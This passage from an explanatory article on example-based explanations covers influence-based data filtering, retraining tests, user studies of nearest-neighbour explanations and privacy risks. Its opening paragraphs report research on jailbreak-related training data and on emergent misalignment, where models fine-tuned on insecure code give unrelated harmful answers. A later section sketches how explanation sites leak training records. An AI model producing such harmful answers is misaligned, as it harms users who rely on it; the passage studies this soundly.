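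The reason the filter works is less clear. It removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets about jailbreaks and unsafe requests, compared with 8% of one mathematics subset. One removed example is a plain refusal of an illegal request. Learning to refuse should not make a model less safe, so the score probably depends partly on subject matter, because refusals and unsafe answers discuss the same crimes. Reddy and colleagues also found that the removed mathematics examples contained Python error messages 1.7 times as often as the ones kept, and they suggest that training on short, direct answers may make a model more likely to comply immediately. They call these patterns suggestive only. Developers could test these ideas by retraining after removing just the error messages or putting the refusals back.

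A second experiment tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the unrelated harmful answers that models give after training on it. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure programs, the gradient of a random insecure program was closer to those answers than the gradient of a random secure program in 86.5% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen.

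Reddy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of emergent misalignment. But the fine-tuned models had trained on the same insecure programs and not on the secure ones, which could make the two groups' gradients differ for reasons unrelated to harm. A better test would use insecure programs that the models had never seen. Because the figures were low before fine-tuning, a developer also couldn't have used this comparison to screen the code in advance.

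### What a repair proves

Suppose a hospital's program mislabels a scan, and a developer deletes 50 training scans identified as influential by an influence method. The mistake disappears in nine of ten retrained models, compared with three of ten after deleting 50 random scans with the same labels. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction only about 2% of the time, so the developer can reasonably say that the identified scans, as a group, contributed to the mistake.

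The result doesn't show that every scan in the group mattered. Five wrong labels among the 50 might account for the whole effect. Splitting the group in half and retraining with each half removed in turn would narrow down which scans mattered. A repair also doesn't confirm the developer's explanation for the fault. If the cited scans all came from one machine, deleting them also removes that machine's image noise, its patients and its technicians' labelling habits from the training data.

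Deleting examples tests whether the model would still produce the behaviour without them. Kowal and colleagues instead trained on the selected examples alone, and the tenfold rise shows that these examples are enough to produce the behaviour, even if the rest of the data could produce it too.

A failed repair is harder to interpret, because inaccurate scores are only one possible cause. Near-copies of the deleted examples may have remained in the data, or the behaviour may come from pretraining, in which case changing the fine-tuning data would not remove its source. The developer can easily check for the second cause before ranking any examples, by running the model from before fine-tuning on the same test cases. If that model already shows the behaviour, the developer can look for the cause in the earlier training data.

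## What people learn from the examples

A doctor may learn nothing about a diagnostic model from the six training scans cited to explain its diagnosis, even if retraining confirms that those scans changed the diagnosis. Studies of users measure four things: whether people like an explanation, trust the model, make better decisions with its help, and can predict what it will do. Only the last directly tests whether they understand the model.

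A doctor could like the program because it shows real scans, and trust it because they look convincing. She could make better diagnoses just because the labelled scans remind her what a tumour looks like. Measures of performance and satisfaction can also conflict. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which slowing people down improved their use of a model's advice but made the experience less pleasant.

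### Designing a study that separates the four

Suppose a developer wants to know what doctors learn from nearest neighbours. Every doctor sees a new scan and the model's prediction. The developer then assigns each doctor at random to see nothing more, five random training scans with the predicted label, or the five nearest training scans with that label. These are invented results:

| Group | Rating of the explanation (1–5) | Trust in the model (1–5) | Correct diagnoses | Correct predictions of the model's answers |
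|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | – | 3.1 | 70% | 55% |
| Random scans | 3.9 | 3.6 | 76% | 56% |
| Nearest scans | 4.2 | 3.9 | 77% | 57% |

Diagnosis improved by 7 points with the neighbours and by 6 with random scans, so most of the benefit came from seeing any labelled scans. Without the middle row, the developer would credit the neighbours with the whole gain. The doctors rated the explanation 4.2 out of 5, but the last column barely changes, so they learned almost nothing about the model from it.

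To measure the last column, the developer gives the doctors a practice round with explanations, then shows them new scans without the model's answers or any examples and asks them to predict the model's answers. If the model is right on 90% of these scans, a doctor who diagnoses perfectly can predict 90% of its answers by giving her own diagnosis. The developer should therefore choose scans so that the model is wrong on about half of them, which lowers that strategy's score to 50%.

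The developer should also report the accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. An explanation that persuades doctors to accept every prediction raises their accuracy when the model is right and lowers it when the model is wrong, so their average accuracy depends on how many of the predictions in the study are wrong.

Small studies can miss a real effect. If doctors' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, the developer needs about 63 doctors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. With 20 per group, the chance is about a third.

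### Studies of liking and trust

Early studies mostly measured whether people found examples convincing. Cunningham and colleagues (*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, 2003) built a program that predicts blood-alcohol levels and compared explanations that cite a similar case with ones that state a rule. The cases scored significantly better. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) cite this as evidence that cases are more convincing than rules in some domains. However, a program could cite an equally convincing case for a wrong prediction. The same limitation applies to Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020), who compared several explanation methods by asking people which they preferred.

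In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) report a much larger study on QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. They showed training examples to 1,150 users. Normative examples show how other people drew the intended object, while comparative examples show similar drawings of other objects. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations.

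The study measured how well people felt they understood the network, and they could be mistaken about that. It is also doubtful that people benefit from thinking more highly of a system that has just failed. If comparative examples lower people's opinion of the network by showing what it confuses, they may well be the better explanation.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments, with a total of 349 people, in which people judged a classifier's mistakes to be more correct when they saw similar training cases beside them. If the classifier reads a badly written 6 as a 0, for example, the 6's neighbours may persuade people that the digit is ambiguous. That is a reasonable conclusion about the digit, but someone looking for faults in the classifier may then overlook one. People's trust also fell once the classifier's error rate rose above about 4%.

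In a later study, *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), participants judged both familiar digits and digits from the Kannada script of southern India. They always saw three nearest neighbours, and the classifier was wrong on 43% of the items. This design can show how familiarity changes people's reactions to explanations, but not what the neighbours add, because there was no condition without them.

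Recent studies of other kinds of explanation still often rely on ratings. For *MetaExplainer* (2025), 20 students and researchers who work with AI rated their satisfaction with five types of explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that short texts written by language models improved people's perceived understanding of visual explanations and their perceived trust. Neither result shows that people could predict a model's behaviour better.

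### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested people's decisions instead of their opinions. They showed 320 people an image, the label that a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, by Euclidean distance in the network's last convolutional layer. Others saw one of three kinds of heatmap. Two kinds highlighted the parts of the image that mattered most to the network's prediction. The third, a salient-object map, came from a separate program that marks the main object without using the network.

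| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on everyday images | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | **76.1%** | 57.2% |

Before each question, everyone saw three random training images from the predicted class, along with a short definition, so the group in the first row also served as a random-example group. This makes the gain of almost 4 points on everyday images better evidence that similarity matters. But each group had only about 30 people, and the paper reports statistically significant differences only from the GradCAM and salient-object groups. In a smaller test, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with neighbours, at 76.7% compared with 68.0% for GradCAM.

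The neighbours helped most when they made the network's mistake obvious. The network had labelled one bird a lorikeet, but the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. Most people can't tell similar dog breeds apart by such differences. When an attacker had altered a dog photograph to fool the network, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

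The poor result for dogs also depends on the mix of images. The network's label was right for only a third of the images in the table, because Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had deliberately included many mistakes and altered images. When they left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, neighbours gave the best result for dogs, 82.9%. Accepting or rejecting labels by the network's confidence alone gave 81.1%.

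### How often the model is wrong

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports a larger study with the same problem. It had 709 participants, about 60 for each method on each of two image collections. One of the systems, CHM-Corr, finds the 50 training images nearest to the new one and re-ranks them using the five best-matching pairs of regions between each training image and the new one. It then takes a vote among the top 20 and draws boxes around the matched regions in the images it shows.

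The study tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong labels. On photographs of birds, people rejected 41% of the wrong labels when they had no explanation, 33% when they saw plain neighbours, and 53% when they saw matched regions. The last column below shows each group's estimated accuracy if people behaved the same way but only 15% of the labels were wrong, which is close to the classifiers' actual error rate.

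| Explanation | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Accuracy, half of labels wrong | Accuracy, 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 90% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| Plain neighbours | 33% | 96% | 64.8% | **86.8%** |
| Matched regions | 53% | 86% | **69.7%** | 81.1% |

When the model makes few errors, people score highest with plain neighbours and lowest with matched regions. Someone who accepted every label would score 85%, more than people scored with matched regions.

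However, accuracy may be the wrong aim. Among 1,000 birds with 150 wrong labels, people shown matched regions would catch about 80 errors, while people shown plain neighbours would catch about 50. The group shown matched regions would also reject about 119 correct labels, compared with 32 for the other group. If the images were scans and each rejection led to a second opinion, a hospital might accept 87 more unnecessary second opinions to catch 30 more errors.

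The groups worked with different classifiers, so they also saw different images and mistakes. The fairest test of the boxes compares groups that saw CHM-Corr's images with and without them. On birds, the group without boxes scored 65.7%, 4 percentage points below the group with them. On everyday images, the boxes made no significant difference (77.2% with them and 77.6% without). Marking regions seems to help when people don't already know what to look for.

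Plain neighbours may have been so persuasive because the system showed only those that supported its prediction. It took a vote among 20 training images but showed at most five, all from the winning class. A bird whose predicted species got 7 of the 20 votes could appear with five images of that species and none of the 13 neighbours from other species, although the screen did give the vote as a confidence of 35%.

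### When neighbours reveal the model's mistakes

Chen, Liao and colleagues let the neighbours disagree. They asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, either to judge whether someone earned over $50,000 or to guess a person's profession from an online biography. Each person made 16 decisions alone and later made the same decisions with help from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For half of these, they saw LIME's scores for the input features. For the other half, they saw the two nearest training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. Counts in the paper give these accuracies:

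| Task and model's prediction | Alone | Feature scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, model right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, model wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Profession, model right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Profession, model wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

Feature scores and examples both raised people's accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, feature scores led people to accept many of its mistakes, while people shown examples did about as well as they had alone. Overall, people shown examples were 71% accurate on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the model on the same cases.

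That advantage over the model also depends on how often the model is wrong, and Chen, Liao and colleagues had included extra cases that it got wrong. On ordinary test data, the model was right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for profession. If people behaved as they did in the study, they would score 80.7% and 75.8% on that data, almost the same as the model alone. The study also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can't show how much the examples helped beyond the predictions themselves.

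The counts suggest that the examples helped mainly by warning people that the model was unreliable on similar cases. People saw examples in 78 decisions where the model was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, and people correctly overruled it in 20 of the 23. They did so in only 14 of the other 55.

A developer who copies this display with neighbours from the training data may lose that warning. Many neural networks make almost no errors on their training data, so nearly every neighbour would appear with a correct prediction. The developer could instead search labelled cases kept out of training, and say in the caption where they came from.

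People also learned about the task from the examples. One participant saw an organisation in a neighbour's biography, worked out that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher". That improved the decision, but it doesn't show that the participant understood the model, which only counted words and may not have used the organisation's name.

Earlier findings on reliance are mixed. Chen, Liao and colleagues report that Wang and Yin found examples worse than feature scores at helping people rely on a model appropriately, while other studies found them better at revealing errors. The studies used different tasks and chose examples differently, and their results are hard to compare without knowing whether the examples could contradict the model's prediction.

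### Testing whether people can predict the model

There is much less evidence on whether people can predict a model's behaviour after seeing examples. *Evaluating XAI* compared rules with examples. According to anonymous reading notes published online, rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided the system's advice, but neither rules nor examples taught them to predict what the system would do. The notes are a weak source, but the result is consistent with the possibility that people can judge an explanation useful without learning how the model behaves.

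Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a study, with 28 students, of explanations that the models wrote themselves. It measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's answers to altered questions after reading an explanation. A developer could run the same test with training examples in place of the model's own explanations.

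The sentence classifier that seemed to link colour words with contradiction would make a good test case. People would see its nearest neighbours, all contradictions that mention colours, and then predict its answers for new sentence pairs. If a pair mentions colours but contains no contradiction, someone who has noticed the pattern should expect the model to answer "contradiction", while someone who relies on the meaning of the sentences will expect the correct answer. The developer can then run the model to see which prediction is right.

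None of the experiments described above showed people examples selected by influence. We can't assume their results apply to such examples, because an influential example may look nothing like the new input. A doctor who is shown a benign scan as support for a prediction of "malignant" may reject the explanation as absurd even though it is correct, or imagine a resemblance between the two scans to make sense of it.

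### Guessing what the examples have in common

Even when an example really is similar, the reader has to guess which shared feature mattered. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) recognised in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that users may not see why a cited case is relevant, and that the nearest case isn't always the best one to show. In the income study, people judged similarity by whatever they thought important, such as education or working hours, so a case that seemed similar to one person could seem irrelevant to another.

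Contrasting cases can help people narrow down which features the model relied on. Poché and colleagues describe two kinds. A counterfactual, also known as a near miss, is the closest case to which the model gives a different prediction. A semi-factual is the most distant case that still gets the same prediction. If the new object and its neighbour are both red and round, a green ball that gets the same prediction suggests that the colour isn't necessary, and a red box that gets a different one suggests that the shape matters.

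Comparing an input with a contrasting case works well only if the two differ in few respects. Two real scans may differ in the patient's age, the machine, the angle and the tumour, so a contrasting case from the training data may leave several possible reasons for the model's prediction. Editing the new input gives a cleaner comparison. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis et al., 2021) presents an interface for heart traces that shows an input's nearest neighbours and lets the user alter the trace to see how the output changes. If a doctor flattens one wave and the new nearest neighbours have different diagnoses, she has learned that the model responds to that wave.

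A program can also describe the relevant similarities in words. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham studied a program that advises on treating bronchiolitis, a lung infection. It cites earlier patients, adds text that highlights the relevant aspects of their cases, and gives its confidence. Practitioners found it more useful with these explanations. But the text has to come from the calculation that selected the cases, because a language model that writes it afterwards by comparing two scans may name a similarity that the classifier never used.

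Similarity scores need a point of comparison. A cosine of 0.92 means little if two random scans typically have a cosine of 0.90. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest treating a cited case as applicable to every input within a fixed distance, then measuring how often the model gives those inputs the same prediction. They call this rate sufficiency. A caption could then read, "The model predicts 'malignant' for 94% of new scans this close to the cited one." The hospital can check this claim, but the doctor still doesn't know which feature makes the scans close.

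### Reading similarity as cause

A doctor who sees a similar training scan may also conclude that the model would have answered differently without it. None of the studies above tested how often people make this mistake. A developer could test it by showing everyone the same neighbours under different captions and asking whether the prediction would change if those scans had not been in the training data. Retraining the model without them would show which answers are correct.

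A caption such as "similar cases; removing them might not change the result" may be enough to prevent the mistake. But people may well ignore small print, in which case the developer could show the result of the retraining beside the examples. Retraining takes too much computation to do for every patient, but it would be feasible for a few cases used to train the staff.

### Private records

An explanation by example usually has to show another patient's scan, whereas a heatmap can explain a prediction without doing so. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies of privacy and explanations in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They warn that examples can breach privacy directly by revealing records. They also describe attacks that use explanations to find out whether someone's record was in the training data, infer sensitive facts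 about people, or reconstruct the whole training set.

Suppose a public website shows five of its 10,000 training scans for each scan that a visitor uploads. A visitor could collect every training scan with as few as 2,000 uploads, though in practice it would take more because some scans would appear repeatedly. A visitor who already has another person's scan could also upload it. If the site returns the same image, the visitor learns that the person's scan was in the training data, and the label reveals the diagnosis.

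Removing names doesn't prevent this, because the image identifies the record. Limiting the number of uploads slows down someone who wants the whole collection, but a single upload is enough to check one person. The hospital can restrict the examples to staff who are already allowed to see the records, or show only scans from patients who have agreed.

The second option changes the explanation. If the three nearest patients have refused permission, the program will show the fourth, and the caption should read "the closest case we may show" instead of "the closest case". With influence scores, leaving out a private scan could hide the main reason for a prediction. The program can still report that it has withheld an influential scan, as long as the notice doesn't reveal whose it was.
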